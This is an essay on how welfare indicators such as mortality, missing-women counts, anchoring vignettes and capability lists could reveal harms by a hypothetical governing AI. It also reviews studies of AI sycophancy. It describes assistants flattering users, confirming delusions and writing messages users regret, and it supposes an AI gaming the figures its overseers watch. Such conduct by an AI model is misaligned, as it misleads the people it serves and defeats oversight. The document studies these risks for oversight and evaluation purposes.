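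The survey gave mixed evidence on whether deprived people are less aware of their illnesses. Onur and Velamuri found no relationship between household spending and under-reporting, but literate people were about 7 percentage points less likely to miss their high blood pressure. In *Differential health reporting error among older adults in India* (2023), Choi, Basu and colleagues used a much larger sample of 64,866 people aged 45 or over, and counted people as reporting accurately if medicine had brought their blood pressure down. They found that people with little or no schooling were more likely than better educated people to miss both high blood pressure and depression. People above the poverty line accounted for this result, which does not fit the idea that the poorest are the least aware.

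Choi and colleagues measured depression with ten questions about symptoms and compared the scores with whether people reported a diagnosis. The share with depressive symptoms exceeded the share reporting a diagnosis by about 50 percentage points among people with no schooling and about 30 points among those with graduate degrees. The symptom questions still relied on what people said about their feelings, but they revealed distress that a question about diagnosis had missed. This supports Baber's view that better questions would uncover many hidden complaints.

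### What people mean by good health

Surveys often ask people to rate their own health, and two people in the same condition may give different ratings because they have different standards. Researchers can measure this difference in standards by asking everyone to rate the same fictional patients, using short descriptions called anchoring vignettes.

Suppose a vignette describes a woman who can walk 200 meters but gets out of breath on stairs. A villager says that she has no difficulty moving around, and that he has none either. A city dweller says that she has moderate difficulty, and that he has moderate difficulty too. The two men rated themselves differently, but each gave himself the same rating as the woman, so their mobility is probably about the same.

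Dasgupta, in *Systematic measurement error in self-reported health* (2018), applied the method to 10,873 people in six Indian states, which did not include Bihar or Kerala. The first step relates each person's rating of a vignette to his or her characteristics:

Vᵢ = Xᵢβ + uᵢ

Here Vᵢ is person i's rating of the fictional patient, Xᵢ is a list of characteristics such as age, schooling and household spending, and uᵢ covers everything else. Everyone rates the same patient, so if the part of β for schooling is not zero, people with different amounts of schooling are applying different standards.

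The method assumes that everyone understands the story in the same way, and that people judge themselves by the standards they apply to the patient. Dasgupta tested the second assumption with another equation:

Sᵢ = αOᵢ + Xᵢb + vᵢ

Sᵢ is the person's rating of their own health, and Oᵢ stands for measurements such as walking speed, memory and body weight. Any effect of schooling that remains after accounting for measured health should again reflect different standards. The two equations gave the same pattern of bias, which supports the assumption. But schooling, income and similar characteristics left much of the variation in people's standards unexplained, so correcting for them would remove only part of the bias.

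Vignettes might also help detect preference shaping. If an AI gradually persuaded a whole country to expect less of its health, people's ratings of the same fictional patient should improve. The method would fail if the AI persuaded people only that their own condition was fine, because they would then judge themselves more leniently than the patient.

Chen and Mahal, in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (2010), looked for differences in the standards people use to rate their own health. They did this without vignettes, using a 1995–96 survey of about 34,000 people aged 60 or over. They grouped people by sex, education, region and whether they lived in a town, then tested whether the same hospital stays, chronic illnesses and disabilities led to the same self-rating in different groups. For women, region generally made a significant difference, while education made little difference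 within a region.

People seem to judge their finances by local standards too. *Health and Well-Being in Udaipur and South Africa* (Case and Deaton, 2009) compared villages in India's Udaipur district with a rural area of South Africa and Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town. Households placed themselves in one of five financial categories. Those that chose the poorest category in Khayelitsha typically spent about $122 per person each month, after adjusting for prices, while those that chose the second-richest category in Udaipur typically spent about $63. Within each place, though, households that put themselves in a higher category spent more.

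This suggests how Sen and his critics could both be largely right. People who share a doctor, a school and a set of neighbors tend to use similar standards, so their answers can be a fair guide to which of them is worse off. Answers from places with very different standards are much harder to compare. The division between local and distant comparisons isn't perfect, because Dasgupta found differences between social groups as well, as did Choi and colleagues.

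A governing AI would influence a whole country at once. The sick might still report worse health than the healthy, and the poor worse health than the rich, so the test that Subramanian and colleagues used would give a reassuring result. But comparing this year's answers with those from before the AI took over would raise the same problem as comparing Bihar with Kerala. Physical measurements are most valuable for such comparisons.

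### Missing women

People who have died can't answer a survey, so even if every answer is honest, the survey leaves out those whom a society has treated worst. Sen's best-known use of population figures was to estimate how many women were missing from the population because of unequal treatment.

Given similar food and medical care, women tend to survive better than men, as Sen explained in an essay for The New York Review of Books. Yet in 1987 Sen reported that developing countries as a whole had only 97 women for every 100 men, compared with about 106 in Europe and North America. Africa was poor but had 102. He asked how many more women a country would have if it had the African ratio:

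missing women = (African ratio − actual ratio) × number of men

Amartya Sen's *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1998) gives China 0.94 women per man and 599 million men. Against a benchmark of 1.02 women per man, that means (1.02 − 0.94) × 599 million, or about 48 million, missing women. Sen's 1987 estimates were about 38 million for China and 30 million for India.

The estimated number of missing women in China depends heavily on the ratio of women to men used as the benchmark. With 599 million men, each change of 0.01 in that ratio changes the estimate by about 6 million. The ratio for Europe and North America gives 72 million, but that benchmark is too high, partly because those populations are older and women outnumber men most at advanced ages. A cautious benchmark of equal numbers of men and women still gives 36 million.

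The method needs only a census, which makes it useful where death records are poor. It can also reveal a harm that even the people harmed accept. Sen thought an unequal division of food and care within a family can seem natural and legitimate to everyone involved, including those who get less. A government that relied on complaints might have received very few about this.

India's ratio of women to men fell from 0.972 in 1901 to 0.935 in 1981, even as both sexes came to live much longer. An overseer who watched only average life expectancy across the country would have seen steady progress and could have missed the falling ratio.

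The calculation doesn't show why the women are missing. Some may have died as neglected infants and others in childbirth. Parents may have aborted female fetuses, or census takers may have missed some living women. Migration also distorts local ratios. Kerala had 1.03 women per man, while Haryana and Punjab had 0.87 to 0.88, but part of that difference could come from men leaving Kerala to work elsewhere.

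Sen looked for a cause by comparing five large regions of Africa and Asia. He suspected that women who earn money outside the home get a better share of the family's resources. Africa outside the north ranked first for both women's employment and women's life expectancy, each measured relative to men's. Southern Asia ranked fourth for employment and last for life expectancy. But northern Africa ranked last for employment, and women's life expectancy there was about 5% higher than men's, while in southern Asia it was about 1% lower. Five regions are too few to settle the question, and Sen drew no definitive conclusion from them.

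### How quickly do deaths reveal a failure?

Sen gave three reasons for using mortality to judge how well a society is doing.

1. People value living longer for its own sake.
2. They need to be alive to do almost anything else they value.
3. High death rates tend to accompany other deprivations that are harder to measure, such as illness and poor medical care.

The third reason is the least reliable for a society run by AI, because it relies on patterns observed in societies run by humans. An AI might break those patterns, for instance by keeping people alive efficiently while neglecting their chronic pain.

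Sen argued that mortality can change fast enough to help judge current policy, in answer to the objection that it changes too slowly. His example was Russia, where death rates rose sharply in the years after 1989. Mortality also changed quickly in South Africa. According to Case and Deaton, life expectancy there was three years higher than in India in 1990 and fourteen years lower in 2000, mainly because of AIDS. South Africa's income per person in 2000 was more than three times India's, so anyone judging by income would have thought South Africans much better off.

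Life expectancy can fall this fast because of how statisticians calculate it. The figure for 2000 is the average length of life that babies born that year would have if they faced the death rates of 2000 at every age, not a forecast of how long they will live, so it drops as soon as death rates rise.

But the deaths may come long after the mistake that caused them. Without treatment, people typically live for about ten years after becoming infected with HIV, so many of the South Africans who died in the late 1990s had caught the virus in the 1980s. If a governing AI relaxed the rules on a chemical that causes cancer after 20 years, the death rate would not rise until it was too late for many people. Sen's answer works for harms that kill quickly, but for slower ones overseers would need earlier signs, such as infection rates or the amount of the chemical in people's blood.

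Even a simple trend in death rates can be hard to interpret. In 2015 Case and Deaton reported that the death rate among white, non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, while it continued to fall in other rich countries. They attributed much of the increase to drugs, alcohol and suicide. Other researchers then pointed out that the average age within this group had risen slightly as the large postwar generation passed through it, which would by itself raise the group's death rate.

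A group's death rate can rise because its members are older on average, even if the risk at each age stays the same. Suppose that each year 300 of every 100,000 people aged 45 to 49 die, and 450 of every 100,000 aged 50 to 54. If 55% of the group are in the younger band, the rate for the whole group is 367.5 per 100,000. If the two bands become equal in size, the rate rises 2%, to 375. Adjusting the American figures for age made the increase smaller and showed that it was concentrated among women. The American figures still contrasted with those of other rich countries, where death rates had fallen substantially.

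The Russian and American cases show that death rates can reveal a social failure within a few years, but neither is a good example of contentment hiding a disaster. Russians complained bitterly about conditions in the 1990s, and middle-aged white Americans reported more pain and worse health as their death rate rose. The evidence that death rates can reveal a failure when people are not complaining comes mainly from the Indian surveys and the missing women.

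### From detecting harm to blaming a ruler

Real rises in deaths are as ambiguous as the one in the invented country. In Russia, heavy drinking increased, the economy collapsed and the health service declined at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. AIDS would have killed many South Africans under any government, but a better one could have saved some of those who died.

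Physical measures can also conflict. Case and Deaton found that the South Africans were taller and heavier than the Indian villagers, which suggests better nutrition. But in 38% of Khayelitsha households with children, a child had missed a meal in the past year for lack of money, compared with 10.5% in Udaipur. Different expectations may explain some of the gap, since what counts as a missed meal can vary by place. Anecdotal evidence from clinics in Khayelitsha also suggested that malnourished children often had obese mothers. An overseer who tracked only adult weight would have missed those children.

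The people in these studies had adapted to hardship or custom, or had never learned that they were ill. No capable agent was trying to make them content or changing its behavior in response to what researchers measured. The evidence is encouraging in one respect, since ordinary medical tests and censuses found harms that people had not reported. But unlike poverty or custom, a governing AI that knew which figures its overseers watched could learn to keep those figures at acceptable levels while doing harm elsewhere.

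Sen could compare Bihar with Kerala and China with Africa because the same influence had not shaped all of them. If one AI ran every region of a country, or several countries used the same system, its mistakes could push the figures in the same direction everywhere. Records from before the AI took over would still provide a baseline, but they would become less useful as medicine improved and the population aged. Leaving some comparable regions under human government would give investigators a better baseline, provided that people there did not get their news and advice from the AI.

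## Studies of AI users whose approval and interests diverge

Users of AI assistants resemble the citizens of a country run by AI more closely than the people in the Indian surveys do, because they regularly talk to a capable system trained partly on users' ratings. That training can teach a system to please people instead of helping them. One common result is sycophancy, in which the system agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy.

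### Conversations that users liked

The largest study of the problem uses real conversations with Claude, an AI assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. In their terms, a conversation disempowers a user if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. (They treat the society-wide loss of human influence as a separate problem.) Transcripts rarely reveal what people truly value, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. It takes three forms:

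- *Reality distortion potential*: the AI could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments to the AI. In a severe case, she trusts nobody else's ethical guidance.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, such as what to say to her husband. In a severe case, she does this in many areas of her life.

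A small AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three forms. On a test set of 50 conversations, its ratings exactly matched people's 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. One level can separate moderate from severe, so the resulting rates are approximate.

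Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the study's four authors, estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Personal topics were riskier than technical ones, with moderate or severe potential of some form in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Even so, at these rates, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

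To find out whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% got a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher approval rate than this for all three forms of disempowerment, consistently across subject areas.

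Part of this difference may be due to timing. The share of thumbs up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, even though they came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. That could account for as much as four percentage points of the difference. People who rate conversations may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. A safer conclusion is that users did not rate the flagged conversations lower, which is enough to make ratings a poor way to detect them.

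Some of the flagged conversations may not have been bad for people. In one test conversation the researchers generated, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock, and asks the AI to "just decide for me". Two possible answers both advise the user to eat and then go back to the report. The researchers classed one as supporting disempowerment because it simply tells the user what to do, while the other ends by asking what sounds more doable. Many tired people would reasonably prefer to be told what to do.

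A preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like, also scored the more directive answer much higher. But across 360 such test conversations, choosing answers by its scores didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. Training on predicted approval might not make this problem worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

### Regret works only when people notice

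Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs or taken actions they didn't endorse. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

One group of about 50 users came to believe elaborate stories, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most still expressed belief in the stories rather than regret. In the rated sample, conversations where users had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs up than average.

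Another group of about 50 users sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, with comments like "it wasn't me". Conversations of this kind got far fewer thumbs up than average.

The contrast results partly from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognized a distorted action by the user's regret, and people who express regret naturally give bad ratings. They recognized a distorted belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. We therefore can't tell from the study what proportion of harmed users notice the harm. It does show that some people remain pleased with an AI that contributed to their serious losses.

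Regret can correct an AI only if the user notices that something has gone wrong, connects it with the AI, and tells someone. A man who sends his girlfriend an AI-written ultimatum may find within the hour that she has blocked him, and he knows that the AI wrote the message. But someone who believes that his family is spying on him may take their worried phone calls as further proof. Unlike people with adaptive preferences, he hasn't lowered his standards, since he wants the truth as much as he ever did and thinks he has it.

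Complaints can also become less informative as developers respond to them. Suppose an AI makes 100 kinds of error, of which users notice 50, and each year its developer fixes 80% of those users complain about. After two years, 2 noticeable kinds remain, along with all 50 hidden ones. Complaints have almost stopped, and users are right that the system has improved, but they can't see 96% of the remaining kinds of error.

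Some of the hidden harm might still appear in records. If a deluded user spends his savings on lawyers, his bank balance falls even if he is grateful to the AI. Sharma and colleagues could not test this because they knew about such losses only when users mentioned them.

### Experiments on flattering answers

Experiments can show whether the AI's behavior causes the harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing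 to use it again.

This is good evidence that flattery can change people's judgment while raising their approval, but all the outcomes were self-reported. Nobody checked whether participants apologized, or asked the other person in the conflict what had happened. Some participants may have been in the right.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the same AI model. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers to factual questions, the accurate version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. But when 200 people each discussed political topics with one of the four versions, they liked the accurate version least. On five-point scales,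 it scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust.

People may have rated the accurate version lower more for its manner than for its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Accuracy and approval were also measured on different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers. In a separate test, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader scored the final emails without being told which version had helped, and found no significant difference in quality. This measure therefore detected no harm from flattery, perhaps because the emails were easy to write.

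Flattery did more damage in a puzzle experiment. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot gave them new sequences.

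| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Had orders to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Had orders to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as usual | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those who used one instructed to confirm their guesses. Confidence fell sharply among people who saw random numbers, which was appropriate because most of them still had the wrong answer.

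Batista and Griffiths argue that this could happen even to a perfectly rational person. Such a person revises her belief in a hypothesis h after seeing an example d by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

Here p(h) is how likely she thought h was beforehand, and p(d | h) is how likely the example would be if h were true. Suppose she gives equal odds to a narrow rule that allows 50 sequences and a broad rule that allows 5,000, including those 50. If the examples are random, 8-10-12 would come up one time in 50 under the narrow rule and one time in 5,000 under the broad one, so seeing it should make her 99% sure of the narrow rule. But she is wrong to treat the example as random if the chatbot chose it because it fitted her guess. She would then have seen it under either rule, so she should still be only 50% sure.

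A governing AI that chose which news stories people saw could mislead them in the same way without lying. If someone suspects that hospitals are improving, ten true stories about good hospitals will make her more confident, even if most hospitals are getting worse.

The puzzle experiment did not measure approval, which is not quite the same as confidence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied a situation closer to everyday AI use, in which novices used an AI to help them fix faulty machine learning programs. High sycophancy led to poor performance, and most users said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

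### Evidence that flattery is less harmful

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary AI, some to a more sycophantic one, and some to none. Everyone then made a final choice.

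The ordinary AI was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favored the user's leaning. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. They should have moved further apart if they took such advice at face value, and 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that they would. Where a decision had a correct answer, advice from the ordinary AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain that is roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

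Extra sycophancy made people's choices converge less. Users also rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable, so their approval was in line with their interests in this experiment.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, much as they discount praise from a salesman. The results also depend on what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter, while the improvement in accuracy was for a mildly flattering AI compared with no AI. A mildly flattering AI could therefore be better than no AI and still worse than an honest one. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about a stock forecast than about whether they treated a friend badly.

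Citizens of a country run by AI would rarely be able to compare it with a less flattering alternative. They might correctly judge that it was better than the old government without realizing that the alternative would have served them even better.

### A month with a chatbot

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. At the end, voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, after adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT.

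If we treat time spent with ChatGPT as a sign of approval, the participants who approved of it more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with real people, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so becoming lonelier may have led them to use ChatGPT more. There was also no group without a chatbot, as both Fang and colleagues and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) point out, so the average changes over the month could reflect the season.

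In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to one of five versions of an AI model, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for friendship. They made the versions by adjusting the model's internal workings. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

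After the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder about conversations ending, a sign of attachment that grew over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10).

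These results suggest that some kinds of approval are more misleading than others. Ratings after a single conversation, which developers often use in training, overstated how much people would like a friendly AI a month later. Repeated ratings partly corrected this. Asking whether people wanted more would have made the friendly AI look better than asking whether they were enjoying it. A government that judged its AI by how often citizens consulted it could therefore rate the AI more highly than if it asked them every month what they thought of it.

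The trial gives stronger evidence that friendliness failed to help than that it did harm. The same is true of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which reports a British trial of 2,302 people in which participants discussed personal problems with an AI for 20 minutes. Of those who did, 75% said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up came two weeks later, and that 60% followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the advice high-stakes. If so many people follow an AI's advice after one conversation, a systematic error in it could affect a whole population before anyone has time to complain.

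### What others could observe

| Study | What participants reported | What others could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Ratings; belief or regret, when they mentioned it | The conversations |
| Cheng and colleagues | Being in the right, willingness to make amends, trust | The conversations, but not what people did afterwards |
| Naveed and Fain | Respect, satisfaction, trust, opinions | The quality of their emails |
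| Batista and Griffiths | Confidence | Whether they found the rule |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Whether they noticed sycophancy | How well they fixed the programs |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Usefulness, enjoyment, confidence | Their choices, and accuracy where there was a right answer |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, socializing, dependence | Time spent with the chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, attachment, emotional and social health | Whether they stayed to say goodbye |
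| Luettgau and colleagues | Whether they followed the advice, well-being | The conversations |

Most of these studies rely on questionnaires for the outcomes that matter most. The preregistered questions for the trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), for example, all concern loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use, which participants rated themselves. A loneliness questionnaire is better than a thumbs up because it is about the person's life instead of the product. But an AI that changed what people expected from friendship could change their answers without changing how many friends they had.

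Kirk and colleagues sensibly tried to get around this by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the trial, and 44% did. Those participants had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who did not (66 points against 36), which suggests that the questionnaire was measuring something real. However, saying goodbye to a chatbot is not a harm, and friendlier versions of the AI did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than colder ones.

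The studies therefore give stronger evidence that approval can miss harm than that objective indicators can detect it. The puzzle and the programming task are the best examples of an outside measure revealing a problem, but both were short and had answers the researchers already knew. None of the studies used medical, financial or death records.

### What a stronger study would measure

A better trial would randomly assign people a flattering assistant, an honest one or none for at least a year. Before the trial began, the researchers would record what participants wanted, so that they could tell whether the AI had changed it. They would then ask about approval every month and, with participants' permission, collect records of their hospital visits, prescriptions, earnings and debts. If the AI had advised a participant about a quarrel, the researchers could ask the other person whether the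 participant had apologized.

Deaths would be too rare to be the main outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each group who experience the outcome. If 0.8% of people die in a normal year, as in the invented country, detecting a 10% increase would take about 204,000 people per group. If 20% normally miss a recommended medical check, detecting a 10% increase would take only about 6,500 per group. A trial of practical size would have to measure early signs of harm and rely on other evidence to link them to deaths.

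Researchers could also test the check directly by planting a small error. An assistant would steer some users towards savings accounts that paid slightly less interest, while praising their financial judgment, and the researchers would repay the losses afterwards. One team of analysts would see only the users' ratings and another only their bank records, and neither would know what the error was or which users it affected. If only the team with the bank records found the error, that would be much better evidence for objective indicators than any of these studies provides. The test would be harder, and closer to the case of a governing AI, if the assistant also knew which records the analysts would see.

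## Disagreement over which goods to measure

Overseers who want to use welfare records to check a governing AI must first decide which parts of life the records should cover. Philosophers have never agreed on what makes a life go well, and every choice of indicators favors some views over others. The overseers might therefore replace the AI's errors about values with their own.

### Lists of what is good for people

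Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) gives examples of what an objective-list theorist might count as good for people: moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. Its examples of bad things include being deceived, being manipulated, losing one's liberty, and taking aesthetic pleasure in something ugly. Most people would agree that being deceived is bad, but few would want a government to keep statistics on whether people enjoy ugly things.

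The legal philosopher John Finnis proposed seven basic goods in 1980: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion, and practical reasonableness (using one's own intelligence to decide how to live). The revised list he made with Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle includes marriage and skilled work, according to NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, suggests loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, and pleasure.

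The best-known list for use in politics comes from Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. She names ten central capabilities:

1. *Life*: not dying early.
2. *Bodily health*: good health, enough food, and shelter.
3. *Bodily integrity*: freedom to move around, safety from assault, and choice about sex and reproduction.
4. *Senses, imagination and thought*: education, free expression, and the chance to enjoy pleasant experiences.
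5. *Emotions*: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. *Practical reason*: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it.
7. *Affiliation*: living with other people and having their respect as an equal.
8. *Other species*: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. *Play*: laughter and recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment*: taking part in politics, owning property, and seeking work on equal terms with others.

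| | Parfit's examples | Finnis (1980) | Rice | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life or health | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close relationships | Parenthood | Friendship | Loving relationships | Yes |
| Running one's own life | Losing liberty is bad | Practical reasonableness | Autonomy | Yes |
| Beauty or art | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pleasure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
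| Religion | No | Yes | No | Freedom of religion |
| Property | No | No | No | Yes |

All four lists include knowledge, some kind of close relationship, and some control over one's own life. Only two mention life or health, which official statistics cover best. But Parfit and Rice were only giving examples, and the death rate can be evidence of well-being even on a view that doesn't list life as a good. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) tries to answer the charge that such lists are arbitrary, but the overseers of an AI could leave that question open if the lists lead to the same warnings.

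Nussbaum meant her list as a minimum. She holds that a society is not fully just unless it secures all ten capabilities for every citizen up to some threshold, and that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she declines to offer a complete assessment of a society's quality of life, because that would require a complete account of what is valuable. A check on a governing AI can be limited in the same way, since it is meant only to detect serious errors.

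But capabilities are harder to count than deaths, because people may choose not to use them. Nussbaum gives the example of the American Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support other people's right to vote. Low turnout in an Amish district therefore doesn't show that people there are unable to vote. Counting legal rights would be just as misleading, because in many countries women may vote on paper but risk violence if they leave the house. An investigator would have to find out whether anything stops people from voting.

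### Why Sen refuses to fix a list

Sen did more than anyone to start the capability approach, but he has never endorsed a permanent list of capabilities. He compared a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) and explained his objections more fully in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005).

Sen accepts lists made for a particular purpose, such as a study of hunger. He objects to a permanent list because anything left off it gets a weight of zero in every future assessment, however circumstances change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic health and elementary schooling, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made that ability important to all Indians. Public discussion can also show that an older list was wrong from the start. Sen credits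 feminist economists with drawing attention to freedoms that earlier writers had barely noticed, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

Even people who agreed on which goods to measure could disagree about how to weight them. Food may deserve priority over shelter where people are dying of hunger, but shelter may deserve it where everyone eats well and many sleep outdoors. Giving one good absolute priority over another doesn't work either, because the smallest gain in the first would then outweigh any loss in the second.

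Sen also thinks no list of capabilities can cover the fairness of procedures. Because women tend to outlive men when both get equal care, a government that cared only about giving everyone an equal chance of a long life could justify giving men more medical attention than women with the same illness. The gap in life expectancy would close, and an overseer watching only that gap would record an improvement even though the government had treated women unfairly.

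Nussbaum replies that a theory of justice has to say which freedoms matter. Some freedoms restrict others, as when a factory's freedom to pollute limits everyone else's freedom to breathe clean air. If each nation may decide for itself whether girls are entitled to education, the list depends on the same subjective preferences that Sen has long criticized as a basis for policy.

She also argues that how strongly people want something is a poor guide to whether it belongs on the list. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot for the freedom to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. She still regards voting as a fundamental entitlement and riding without a helmet as fairly trivial.

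In practice, Nussbaum and Sen are closer than this suggests. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision and wants each country to work out the details, so Germany may restrict speech in ways that would be wrong for the United States. Sen expects some basic capabilities to appear on every list. They differ mainly over whether a philosopher can tell a country that its list is wrong before its citizens have debated it.

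Sen's position seems stronger for a country whose citizens argue freely, and Nussbaum's for one where a single AI has taught most citizens what to value. But a manipulated public's endorsement would not be enough for Sen, whose test is whether a claim would survive "unobstructed discussion" among people with plenty of information. He adds, following Adam Smith, that the discussion should include people looking at the society from a distance. For a country run by AI, this would mean listening to foreigners who get their news and advice from other sources.

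Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that this procedure is not neutral, because Sen takes deliberation to be valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. If she is right, Sen also relies on a value that isn't open to a vote. That commitment is manageable, but it means that anyone who wants the public to choose the indicators should also monitor whether the public can still discuss them freely.

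### What philosophers and the public say

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about half of those who answered the question on well-being accepted or leaned towards an objective-list theory, more than chose desire theories and hedonism combined. This figure overstates their agreement about which goods matter, because the survey did not ask what they would put on the list. Finnis and Rice would both count as supporters of an objective-list theory, though their lists differ.

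Members of the public seem to value many different things. In 2014 Daniel Benjamin and three other economists published a survey in which about 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects of well-being and less of others. The economists used these choices to estimate how much weight people gave each aspect. Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did aspects relating to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values.

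The economists' survey supports measuring more than happiness and offers a way to set weights without leaving them to officials. But the weights come from what people prefer. If the economists repeated the survey after ten years of government by an AI that had taught people to care less about health, health would get a lower weight. The resulting index would hide part of the harm even though the method was working correctly. Nussbaum's example of the motorcyclists raises a similar doubt even where nobody has shaped preferences.

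### How a list becomes a number

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, is the most influential attempt to turn a list into one figure. Sen helped to design it at the request of the economist Mahbub ul Haq. Sen describes it as resting on a "very minimal listing of capabilities", which they chose partly because the statistics were available. It has three parts, for health (H), education (E) and income (Y):

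HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3)

H = (L − 20) / (85 − 20)

Y = (ln g − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

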